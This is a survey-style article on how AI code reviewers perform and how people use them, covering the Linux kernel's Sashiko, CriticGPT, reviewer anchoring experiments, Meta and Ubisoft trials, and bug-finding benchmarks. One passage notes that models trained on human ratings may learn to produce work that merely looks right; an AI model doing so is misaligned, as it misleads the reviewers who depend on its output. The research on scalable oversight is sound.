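The 9% figure is probably too low. On LWN's page about the analysis (*Exelbierd*, 2026), pm215 pointed out that the program recognised an old bug only if the review described it as old. He linked to a review that covered only existing problems without describing them as old, and Exelbierd confirmed that the method would not have counted it. The analysis also sorted findings by subject without checking whether they were correct, so it couldn't settle the argument about false positives.

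Reports of old bugs are hard to classify in any measure of noise. Another commenter, Paul McKenney, noted that such bugs still need fixing, though perhaps not by the person who submitted the patch, especially a newcomer. A reviewer that looked only at changed lines would spare patch authors this work, but it would also miss problems in how new code interacts with old. Exelbierd thought those were probably the hardest problems for human reviewers to find.

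### Different findings on each run

Sashiko's output varies from run to run, as uReview's does, so a second review of a patch may raise points that the first didn't. Stoakes warned that Morton's rule could therefore keep patches "in perpetual flux", and Hildenbrand found it particularly annoying when a revised patch received new bad comments.

Some new findings after a revision are legitimate, because the revision may have introduced new bugs. But because Sashiko's findings also vary between reviews, a single review misses bugs it can find. Suppose each review independently has a 30% chance of reporting a particular bug. One review would probably miss the bug, but the chance that at least one of seven reports it is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. If each review also contained one new false positive, the patch author would have seven false positives to investigate.

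An author who fixes everything in the first review and gets a clean second one therefore has less assurance than it seems. Kernel developers who resend their patches in effect collect everything that any pass reports, whereas Cursor's early Bugbot dropped any bug found in only one pass.

In March, Sashiko also reviewed each new version of a patch without access to the earlier discussion. Morton asked whether it could read an author's justification for a questionable change and drop its objection. Gushchin replied that he planned to give it access to earlier versions of a patch and the whole discussion. That should stop it from repeating points that people have already answered, which was one of the maintainers' worries. But it could also give authors more opportunity to persuade it, intentionally or not, to drop a correct objection.

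### Results by November 2026

Google published its own account of the project in November. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argue that the speed of large open-source projects has always depended on how fast people can review code, so coding agents don't speed up development on their own. Mitchell reports that Sashiko was completing about 1,200 reviews a day across more than 100 mailing lists, and that more than 1,500 developers had replied to it. Google used their replies to refine the prompts and the verification stage.

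It sent reviews by email only to lists whose maintainers had asked for them, and more than 70 had done so. This lets the people responsible for each part of the kernel decide whether to receive reviews, which is close to what Stoakes wanted. In May, LWN's *Leading items* (2026) reported that Morton was getting ready to step down as memory-management maintainer.

Sashiko, now using the newer Gemini 4 Carbon model, detected 75.8% of the bugs in a benchmark of nearly 1,000 past bugs that expert human reviewers had missed. This is a large improvement on the earlier 53% if the two sets of bugs were similarly hard. The fixes are public, so the newer model may have been trained on some of them, which would make the test easier. Like the original test, the benchmark contains only bugs that people missed, so it still can't be used to compare Sashiko with human reviewers.

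Google also looked at what happened after patches were merged, by counting how many needed a follow-up fix within 60 days.

| Group of merged changes | Share needing a follow-up fix within 60 days |
|---|---|
| Average of the 18 releases before Sashiko | 3.4% |
| Linux 7.1 | 2.8% |
| Linux 7.2 | 2.2% |
| Changes with a clean Sashiko review | 0.9% |
| Changes merged despite a critical warning | 7.6% |

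The fall from 3.4% to 2.2% is encouraging, but Google said it couldn't attribute all of it to Sashiko, because many things differ between releases. Human review of memory management patches, for example, had already increased greatly before Sashiko arrived. The fall could also understate Sashiko's effect. Sashiko reports old bugs as well as new ones, so it may have prompted some follow-up fixes that nobody would otherwise have made within 60 days.

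The last two rows come from 21,500 changes that Google tracked. Changes merged despite a critical warning were more than eight times as likely to need a fix as those with a clean review, so Sashiko's verdict carries some information about risk. It is less clear how much the verdict adds to what a maintainer could already see. A spelling correction in a comment will almost always get a clean review and almost never need a fix, while a rewrite of the locking code is risky whatever Sashiko reports. Google would have to compare changes of similar size and difficulty to measure what the verdict adds.

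Some of the 92.4% of critical warnings that were not followed by a fix within 60 days may also have been correct, since some bugs take much longer to surface. Maintainers had seen many of the warnings before they merged the changes, and authors would have fixed the patches where the warning was plainly right, so the changes merged unaltered were mostly those where somebody had dismissed or overlooked the warning. Still, 7.6% of these changes needed a fix, which suggests that people were sometimes wrong to dismiss or overlook the warnings, although the fix may not always have concerned the bug in the warning.

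Google linked Sashiko to more than 2,000 changes in the main kernel during the year, and to more than 500 entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. These counts show that developers use its findings on a large scale. The counts don't measure the time people spent on its mistaken comments, which was Stoakes's main complaint.

### Torvalds and the October changes

In July, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over what goes into it, joined the argument. Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, reports that the dispute centered on Sashiko. Torvalds said that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that AI is a tool, and clearly a useful one.

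In other comments that Mitchell quotes, Torvalds said that Sashiko "tends to be quite good" and that some of its reports were deep, subtle and completely correct. Like Brost, he thought there was usually a reason behind its false alarms. His endorsement matters because he has reviewed kernel code for decades. But it doesn't address the objection from Stoakes, who also thought the tool was useful but opposed making people respond to everything it raised.

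Torvalds saw the basic issue as whether maintainers can trust a patch, whoever or whatever wrote it. AI makes that harder by producing more patches that look plausible but are flawed, and he argued that a reviewer like Sashiko can restore some of the lost trust. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that by October the kernel project had stopped requiring a tag to disclose AI use and was using Meta's AI for code reviews. Corbet had worried about the project's dependence on Google's generosity, which a second company's involvement reduces. Without a required tag, though, maintainers know less about where a patch came from, so they have to rely more on the review when deciding whether to trust it.

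## Surveys and experiments on how people use machine reviews

The kernel's records show how developers responded to Sashiko, but not what they would have noticed without it. To find that out, researchers have to give people code with known faults and compare those who get a machine's review with those who don't. Few experiments have done this, and the two most informative used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old.

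### CriticGPT

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The same programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from the ratings. Because the raters knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded convincing. This partly addresses the worry that models trained on human ratings learn to produce work that merely looks right.

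McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT errors that a person had already noticed. The natural bugs were easier for people to spot and less severe on average. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and more than 80% on planted ones. CriticGPT also caught far more of the planted bugs than the human critics did. The human critics were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The team thought some people could surely beat the model, but that these contractors were typical of the ones who rated ChatGPT's answers.

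CriticGPT's main weakness was that it invented bugs and raised minor quibbles much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a false claim.

In another test, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit, delete or add to. They wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles. They often deleted comments and less often added them, so most of the problems in their critiques were ones CriticGPT had found.

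This only partly supports the hope that people can verify a fault once someone points it out. The assisted critiques still contained more invented bugs and quibbles than critiques people wrote alone, so some of the machine's bad comments got past the people checking them.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. This gap probably overstates how much the critiques helped people find faults. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average to begin with. Some raters may also have believed faults that the critic had invented.

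The code in these tests was short, with no other files to consult, and the contractors had no stake in it. A developer reviewing a colleague's change has more to read and usually knows more about the program.

### Reviewers who start from a machine review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran an experiment closer to ordinary code review. They planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small programs. One logic error made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, completed 72 reviews.

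Developers started each review under one of three conditions, with no existing review, a review by ChatGPT running on GPT-4, or a "perfect" review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the perfect review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants that a machine had produced it.

| | No machine review | ChatGPT's review | "Perfect" review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues in the review provided | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
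| Average issues in the developer's final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Typical share of planted issues found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that developers commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues in total but no more of the planted ones. The issues the review added were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra ones that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra ones averaged 1.6.

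ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers kept most of what it reported. If unaided developers find half the issues and the machine independently finds 42%, the two together should find

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 71%

The actual figure was about 50%. One explanation is that people searched as hard as they would have alone and the machine found nothing they would have missed, which would give the lowest combined figure possible with that much searching. The other is that they searched less once they had the machine's review. Tufano and colleagues favour the second explanation, which psychologists call anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point that somebody else provides.

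The lines that developers commented on offer some support. Unaided developers collectively commented on 484 different lines, while those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371. Part of this difference arises because developers who keep the same machine comments cover the same lines. But each review covered about the same number of lines in all conditions, and the machine had supplied many of the lines in the aided reviews, so the aided developers must have picked out fewer on their own.

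Other experiments make anchoring plausible. Tufano and colleagues cite one by Fregnan and colleagues, with 106 participants, in which people were more likely to find a bug if its file came earlier in the review. In another, by Spadini and colleagues, showing reviewers existing comments helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A reviewer's attention is easy to steer, so comments can help reviewers find serious faults or distract them from those faults.

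The machine review didn't save time either. Aided reviews took longer on average, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even the perfect review didn't save time, because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. They spent about 17 minutes reading and writing comments with the perfect review, and 12 when they wrote their own from scratch. They kept nearly all of its comments, but every one was correct, so this doesn't show whether they would have caught a false one.

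With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend showing the machine's review only after a person has finished their own. This would keep the person's search independent, but it would not save time. Most firms show the machine's review first. Uber's reviewer, for example, typically finishes within four minutes, probably before any person has looked at the change.

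### What newer models change

Later research hasn't replaced this experiment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), which tests how well review agents detect bugs, still cites it as the controlled evidence on how machine reviews affect people.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human and machine reviews but did not measure how reviews affect people. The researchers collected 739 human comments on 240 pull requests and asked ChatGPT-4 to review the same code. ChatGPT recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but raised only 10% of the issues they had raised. If people and machines notice such different things, two independent reviews should find far more than either one, but much of that advantage would be lost if human reviewers anchored on the machine's comments.

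*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to test a different influence on reviewers. Participants reviewed human-written code, some of which was labeled as the work of a fictional AI tool. The AI label did not change their scrutiny, but they took more time. The label concerned only who wrote the code, and participants had no machine review to rely on.

The models have improved a great deal since 2024. Tufano and colleagues gave ChatGPT the text of a program and a one-sentence request, while current reviewers search the whole repository and run code. Sashiko's detection rate on past kernel bugs also rose sharply within eight months. If a machine review contained 80% of the planted issues, final reviews would contain about 70% of them, even if developers kept comments at the same rate as before (89%) and added nothing of their own. That would be well above the 50% that developers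 found alone.

The finding that machine reviews don't help people find serious faults therefore probably won't hold for better models, but the anchoring will remain. As the machine catches more, a larger share of the remaining faults will be in places it hasn't flagged, where people have less reason to look. The results on time may also hold up better than those on defects, since even an error-free review saved no time. Newman and colleagues' 2026 survey is consistent with this, since developers who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes.

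### Reviewers as a filter at Mozilla and Ubisoft

*Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Mozilla and the video game company Ubisoft in which human reviewers decided which machine-written comments reached the code's author. The tool, RevMate, used GPT-4o to suggest comments to the reviewer, who could pass each one on, edit it first, or ignore it and say why. Over about six weeks, 59 reviewers used it in 587 reviews of their colleagues' patches.

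| What reviewers did with RevMate's comments | Mozilla (426 comments) | Ubisoft (1,218 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on to the author | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Ignored, but useful as a tip for the reviewer | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| Ignored, but would have been useful to the author earlier | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Ignored as trivial | 35.4% | 14.6% |
| Ignored as incorrect | 33.3% | 15.1% |
| Ignored for another reason | 6.8% | 6.4% |
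| Opened but not rated | not possible | 33.7% |
| Unsure | 1.9% | 2.7% |

These acceptance rates are far below those that firms report for comments sent straight to authors, but here reviewers were deciding whether to pass each comment on to a colleague. They could reject a correct comment because it wasn't worth the colleague's attention or came too late to be useful. Some reviewers also valued comments they didn't pass on, because investigating them led to something else. One said reviews took slightly longer with RevMate but were better.

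At both companies, reviewers passed along about 18% of comments that suggested reorganising or tidying code, but only about 5% of those about how the program works, which made up roughly four fifths of all comments. GPT-4o may have been worse at writing comments of the second kind, but they are also harder to check. At Ubisoft, the median time between opening a comment and dismissing it was 16 seconds. In that time a reviewer can judge whether a new function name is clearer, but can rarely establish that a claimed bug can't happen. Some of the dismissed comments may therefore have been correct.

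Olewicki and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to one of two versions of RevMate. One could fetch extra code before commenting, and the other imitated past human comments on similar changes. At Ubisoft, reviewers accepted 8.5% of the imitating version's comments and marked 21.7% as incorrect, compared with 5.3% and 8.0% for the version with extra code. Olewicki and colleagues suspect that reviewers accepted more of the imitating version's comments, despite marking more of them as incorrect, because they read more like the ones reviewers usually write. Only 31 people took part at Ubisoft, and the gap in incorrect comments barely appeared at Mozilla, so the pattern might come from a few reviewers' habits. Still, firms that train filters on acceptance risk favoring the kind of comments that reviewers more often mark as incorrect.

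Ubisoft's reviewers spent a median of 43 seconds per patch on RevMate's comments, and 24 of the 37 people who answered a survey said RevMate slowed them down at least a little. Reviewers accepted only about one comment for every five patches, so each accepted comment took roughly three and a half minutes of their time, and probably more, since a few patches took several minutes. That time is well spent if the comment prevents even an ordinary bug.

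At Ubisoft, authors later changed the code near 74% of the machine comments that passed this filter, and near 73% of a sample of human comments. There were only 69 such machine comments, and reviewers posted them under their own names, so authors had the same reason to act on them as on any other reviewer's request. But the result suggests that much of the gap between human and machine comments in other studies comes from comments a person would never have sent, and perhaps from machine comments lacking the authority of a human name.

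### Machine-written fixes at Meta

Meta ran the largest randomised trials of how machine output affects reviewers. People wrote the review comments, and a model wrote code to fix the problems they raised. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, MetaMateCR. It was meant to save code authors work, and Meta ran the trials to make sure it didn't slow anyone down.

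Showing reviewers AI-written fixes slowed them down at first. In a five-week trial in late 2024, Meta displayed fixes by GPT-4o below the reviewer's comment on some diffs and not on others. Diffs with fixes spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers also spent more time looking at them, by 5.5% or 6.7% (the paper gives both figures). The more fixes Meta displayed, the longer reviews took, even if nobody accepted or rejected the fixes. Engineers said they felt obliged to read and check the machine's code before approving the diff.

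Meta withdrew the feature, then ran a second trial in which authors still saw the fixes but reviewers had to click to open them. The slowdown shrank to about 0.4% for time in review and 1.2% for viewing time, neither distinguishable from zero. Authors applied fixes at nearly the same rate in both trials, for 10.7% of the comments that called for a code change in the first and 10.5% in the second.

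Maddila and colleagues conclude that reviewers probably shouldn't be responsible for fixing authors' code. That is a reasonable division of labour, but the slowdown is partly good news for oversight, because Meta's reviewers checked the machine's output without being told to. Meta then removed most of that checking because it took time, and the trials didn't measure whether it had caught any mistakes. The loss may have been small, since authors still had to accept each fix and automatic tests screened most fixes first. But a firm that measures only review time will tend to remove useful checks along with useless ones.

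### Stated trust, use and warranted trust

Surveys often ask developers whether they trust an automated reviewer. Their stated trust can differ from how much they use the reviewer. Neither shows whether their trust is warranted, which would mean that they rely on the reviewer when it is right and not when it is wrong.

In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) asked nine experienced developers at the telecoms company to use an AI reviewer in their daily work for 15 days. The reviewer ran on small open models of the Llama 2 generation. Four of the nine said it saved them time, but only two used it regularly, and two tried it just once. Developers complained that unsatisfactory reviews merely explained the code, focused on irrelevant areas, or were factually wrong. Ramesh and colleagues call the surveys encouraging, but surveys of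 nine people using such old models provide little evidence about current tools.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that more carefully separated what people said from what they did. Each of the 34 participants saw nine real pull requests with reviews by GPT-4o. Every review recommended accepting or rejecting the change, but the amount of explanation varied.

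| What participants saw | Stated trust, out of 5 | Decisions that matched the AI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | 3.41 | 67% |
| The recommendation and reasons for it | 3.77 | 89% |
| The same, plus detailed explanations attached to particular lines of code | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants reported the most trust in the most detailed explanations but agreed most often with the shorter ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives people more to object to, and every participant who expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning had seen the detailed version. The differences in trust and agreement between the two kinds of explanation are uncertain, because neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A programming error also paired some pull requests with some versions too often, and only 16 of the participants worked as software developers.

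A more basic limit on what the experiment shows about trust is that GPT-4o's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision, so participants never faced a wrong one. The experiment therefore can't show the advantage that a more sceptical developer, who can often tell when the machine is wrong, would have over one who follows it nearly all the time.

| Illustrative developer | Follows correct recommendations | Follows wrong recommendations | Good decisions if the machine is right 80% of the time | Good decisions if it is right 95% of the time |
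|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 90% | 74% | 86% |
| Sceptical | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The sceptical developer does better than the trusting one with the weaker machine, but worse with the stronger one. An experiment in which the machine is always right measures only how developers respond to correct advice, so the trusting developer always looks better. It can't show whether detailed explanations made people usefully critical or just led them to reject good advice. Gao and colleagues say that testing this would require deliberately flawed recommendations.

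The CodeRabbit-sponsored LeadDev survey of engineers and engineering leaders also covered how people check AI-generated code. Kerner reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit benefits if firms believe that their reviewers can't keep up, though some results are awkward for a seller of automated review. For example, 38% said review had become slower since they adopted AI coding tools, and 25% said it had become faster.

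In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. These checks can catch false positives but not missed defects. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said they track no review metrics. Most of these organisations therefore can't tell whether their trust in a clean review is warranted.

### Ignoring a noisy reviewer and relying on a quiet one

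People may stop reading an automated reviewer's comments if too many of them are bad. They may also rely too heavily on a reviewer that posts few comments and is usually right, and stop looking for faults themselves.

Developers often describe from experience how noisy automated reviews lead people to ignore them. An interviewee in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that large numbers of false positives lead people to ignore the feedback and miss the real issues. An interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study said that the first versions of a review bot had been so noisy that people were going to ignore it. In that study's survey, 11% of developers said they had scaled back automated review to avoid annoying colleagues, and 48% had encouraged colleagues to engage with its comments.

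Records of behaviour confirm that people ignore many machine comments. Open-source developers left most machine comments unanswered, and Ubisoft's reviewers opened a third of RevMate's comments without rating them. These records are consistent with the developers' accounts, but they don't prove that noise is the cause. A firm could test this by randomly giving some teams a noisier version of its automated reviewer and measuring how often each group acts on the correct comments.

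The case that people over-rely on machine reviews depends much more on warnings. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worried that over-reliance would lead to shallower review. It was the only one of the most severe challenges they reported for which they offered no helpful strategies. A developer at Beko told Cihan and colleagues about a similar fear. Kamalı and colleagues argue that authors may approve a machine's description of their change without checking it, and that any error in it could then cause mistakes at every later stage of an automated process. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds its theory of how AI affects review from what practitioners have published, including blog posts and vendors' articles. Such opinions are worth taking seriously, but people repeat them to each other, so the number of opinions can overstate the amount of evidence.

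The measured evidence on over-reliance is thin and mixed. In OpenAI's experiment, human checkers let through some of CriticGPT's invented bugs and quibbles, and Tufano and colleagues found signs of anchoring. But people are often quite sceptical of a machine's claims. Meta's reviewers checked machine-written fixes without being told to, reviewers at Mozilla and Ubisoft passed along fewer than one in ten machine-written comments, and Gao and colleagues' participants often overruled correct recommendations.

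But all of these results concern comments or code that people could see. A faulty change with an empty review is a greater danger, because there is no comment for people to doubt. An experiment could test this by giving some people such a change with a note that the machine found no problems, giving others the same change without a note, and counting how many in each group find the fault. Tufano and colleagues' experiment happened to include one empty review of faulty code. ChatGPT reported no issues in the Python version of a stopwatch program, which contained four planted ones. But with an average of two reviews per program in each condition, the experiment was far too small to show whether the empty review made people less careful.

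## Tests of what automated reviewers miss

Tufano and colleagues planted faults in a stopwatch program, and ChatGPT's review of it was empty. If they hadn't known about the faults, the empty review would have suggested that the program had none. Developers' responses can't reveal such a miss, so researchers measure recall on code changes whose defects they already know.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) show in *CR-Bench-v2* that rating an automated reviewer's comments for usefulness can fail to reveal how many defects it misses. They gave Google's Gemini Code Assist 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known defect. Language models judged 78.0% of the tool's comments useful, but it found 8.1% of the known defects.

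OpenAI has a similar difficulty judging how well its reviewer checks code written by the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and that authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. They take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But the share of comments that authors act on could stay the same even if the reviewer regularly overlooked one kind of mistake that Codex makes.

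### Where the known defects come from

| Source of defects | How researchers obtain them | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | Add faults to working code | Faults that arise naturally, which may be of other kinds |
| Human review comments | Collect past comments that identified a problem | Everything the human reviewers missed |
| Bugs fixed after merging | Trace each fix back to the change that caused the bug | Bugs that people caught in review, and bugs nobody has found |
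| Past incidents | Trace an outage or a loss back to a code change | Faults that have not yet done noticeable harm |

Planted bugs give researchers the most control, but a score for finding them doesn't measure the rest of the review. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) reports a small experiment with eight faulty cases, in which the reviewer kept every planted defect it had found in the first round. The paper notes that other correct findings could have disappeared without affecting this result.

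Tracing a fix to the change that introduced the bug is error-prone. Researchers usually look up which earlier change last touched the lines that the fix altered, but that change may only have reformatted them. Researchers also remove bugs that no reviewer could reasonably have spotted. Pereira and colleagues had a language model discard defects that it classified as impossible to infer from the code. This filter is fair to the reviewer, but it may remove some bugs that an experienced human would catch.

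### Human comments turned into tests

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, a benchmark built from human comments on 184 pull requests. One reviewer had commented that a function for checking chat keyboards would crash when given the list [1], which it should reject. A language model turned this comment into a test that calls the function with [1] and passes only if the function returns "False". Zhang and colleagues kept a test only if it failed on the original code and passed on the developer's corrected version.

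To score an automated reviewer, the researchers gave its comments to a coding agent, Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6, which revised the code. The reviewer got credit if the revised code passed the test. The researchers discarded tests that the agent couldn't pass even with the original human comment, so that a failure would reflect the review more than the agent's ability. Of 1,313 human comments, 234 remained after all these steps.

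| Reviewer (results published March 2026) | Comments per pull request | All 234 tests passed | The 42 tests that run the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% |

Together, the four automated reviewers passed 41.5% of the tests, counting a test as passed if at least one of them passed it. The human reviewers scored 100%, but only because the tests consist of problems they had raised.

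The overall pass rates probably understate how many of these problems the tools noticed, because 192 of the tests inspect the text of the code instead of running it, and some of those accept only one solution. In one case, a human reviewer asked for the length limit on a database field to be removed. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it, so the revised code failed the test. On the tests that run the code, Codex did as well as Claude Code with a quarter as many comments.

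The tools also flagged problems that the human reviewers hadn't. Two people read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% useful. So the tools scored low mostly because they flagged different things from people, as ChatGPT-4 did in the earlier comparison with human comments.

Zhang and colleagues name the four products they tested but not the models behind them, and all four products have probably changed since. Still, theirs is the most informative recent comparison of deployed products, partly because it doesn't come from a company that sells one. Qodo, which does sell a reviewer, reports in *AI code review benchmarks* that comparisons by Greptile, Augment and Martian all derive from one collection of 50 pull requests. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

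SWE-Review, another benchmark from 2026, measures whether review improves the final code. As Alenezi describes it, agents write a fix for a reported issue, review it and revise it, and the score is the share of issues they resolve. A software team may care more about this score than about recall, but the score also depends on how good the first attempt was and how well the agent responds to criticism.

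The result also depends on the quality of the tests. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), which also uses hidden tests, reports that developers screened a sample of SWE-bench, a popular collection of real GitHub issues, and removed 68.3% of it because of vague descriptions, potentially unfair tests or similar problems. Pereira and colleagues drew their 174 pull requests from the remainder.

### Bugs caught before and after merging

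*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* introduces a much larger benchmark, CRBugBench, published in October 2026. Its public part contains 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. A human reviewer caught the bug before merging in half of the changes, and the bug surfaced later in the rest. The automated reviewer gets the repository as it stood at the time, without being told that the change contains a bug. Three language models from different companies then vote on whether any of its first five comments identifies the bug.

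| Model, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool | Bugs caught by people before merging | Bugs discovered after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

Every model did worse on the bugs that had escaped human review. A benchmark built only from human review comments is therefore likely to overstate how well a model finds the bugs people miss, where its help matters most.

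Averaged over both halves, recall rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% with Opus 5, released in July. Such rapid change makes it easy to mistake an old score for the current level. Pereira and colleagues published their results a month after CRBugBench, but their best systems found only about 33% of the defects. Those systems used older models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, in much simpler set-ups, and were tested on different defects. The 71.9% figure may also be out of date, because Anthropic has since released newer models.

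The paper also estimates that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half. This assumes that people would search just as hard with a machine review in front of them. The signs of anchoring in Tufano and colleagues' experiment give some reason to doubt that. The estimate also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered.

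Recall was up to 25.5% lower on another 800 changes, from two very large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, but this difference explained only about a fifth of the gap in recall. The private code was certainly not in the models' training data, but the public projects, and perhaps even the bug fixes, may have been, which could explain some of the rest. A firm with a large private codebase should therefore expect lower recall than in the tests on public projects.

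### How filtering loses serious bugs

In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much filtering lowers recall on faults that had cost a company money. They worked with Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and used its fault reports to find the C++ changes that caused the faults. Their main measure, Key Bug Inclusion, is the share of these changes for which the review identifies the fault behind the loss. They also measured the false alarm rate, the share of comments that were irrelevant or wrong.

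Their reviewer gives the model the changed code and other lines that use the same variables. The model scores each of its own comments for triviality, truth and severity, and later stages discard comments based on these scores. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, an open model from 2024.

| Comments kept | Key Bug Inclusion | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all comments | 37.0% | 94.4% |
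| After removing those scored as trivial or false | 33.3% | 92.0% |
| The five most severe of these | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| The three most severe of these | 17.8% | 90.0% |
| Three reviewers, with their top five comments merged | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| The same, after a validator rechecked them | 20.0% | 75.4% |

The scores imply a test set of 45 faults, so the validator reduced the faults caught from 14 to nine. In exchange, developers would have had far fewer bad comments to read. Cutting the list from five comments to three was a much worse trade, since it lost almost a third of the faults and hardly changed the false alarm rate. The model's severity scores evidently weren't a good guide to which comments mattered.

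Newer models seem to rank their comments better. In CRBugBench, 89% of the bugs the agents found were in their first three comments. A firm can therefore probably limit a current reviewer to a few comments per change without losing as much as Kuaishou would have. It would still lose some bugs, since Opus 5 found 79.6% of the pre-merge bugs in its first five comments but 48.3% in its first.

### Security flaws

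A reviewer can comment on the right line for the wrong reason, which makes it hard to decide what counts as finding a bug. Yang, Yang and colleagues set a strict standard in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (October 2026). Their test, SecPRBench, gives a reviewer credit only if it explains the cause of a security flaw, as judged by Claude Opus 5.5. They collected 265 real changes that had introduced or failed to remove a flaw in one of nine widely used projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. In most cases they confirmed the flaw by running an attack that worked on the changed code but not on the repaired version.

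| Model | Flaws found | Flaws found by the first comment |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45–57% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44–46% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 43–46% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% |

The differences among the top four could easily be due to chance. The last column gives ranges because the judge didn't always identify which comment had earned the credit.

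In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, one small change to the download tool curl left a request pointing to memory that the program would already have released. All eight models commented on the file, but four reported almost the opposite mistake, that the program would fail to release the memory.

A looser test that scored comments only by their location would have counted many of these as successes. Yang and colleagues also ran the models on versions with the flaw fixed, and about three quarters of the reviews still commented on one of the relevant files. The looser test would therefore have credited the models with finding flaws that were no longer there. The strict score may understate a review's practical value, though, because a developer who investigates a mistaken comment may discover the real flaw.

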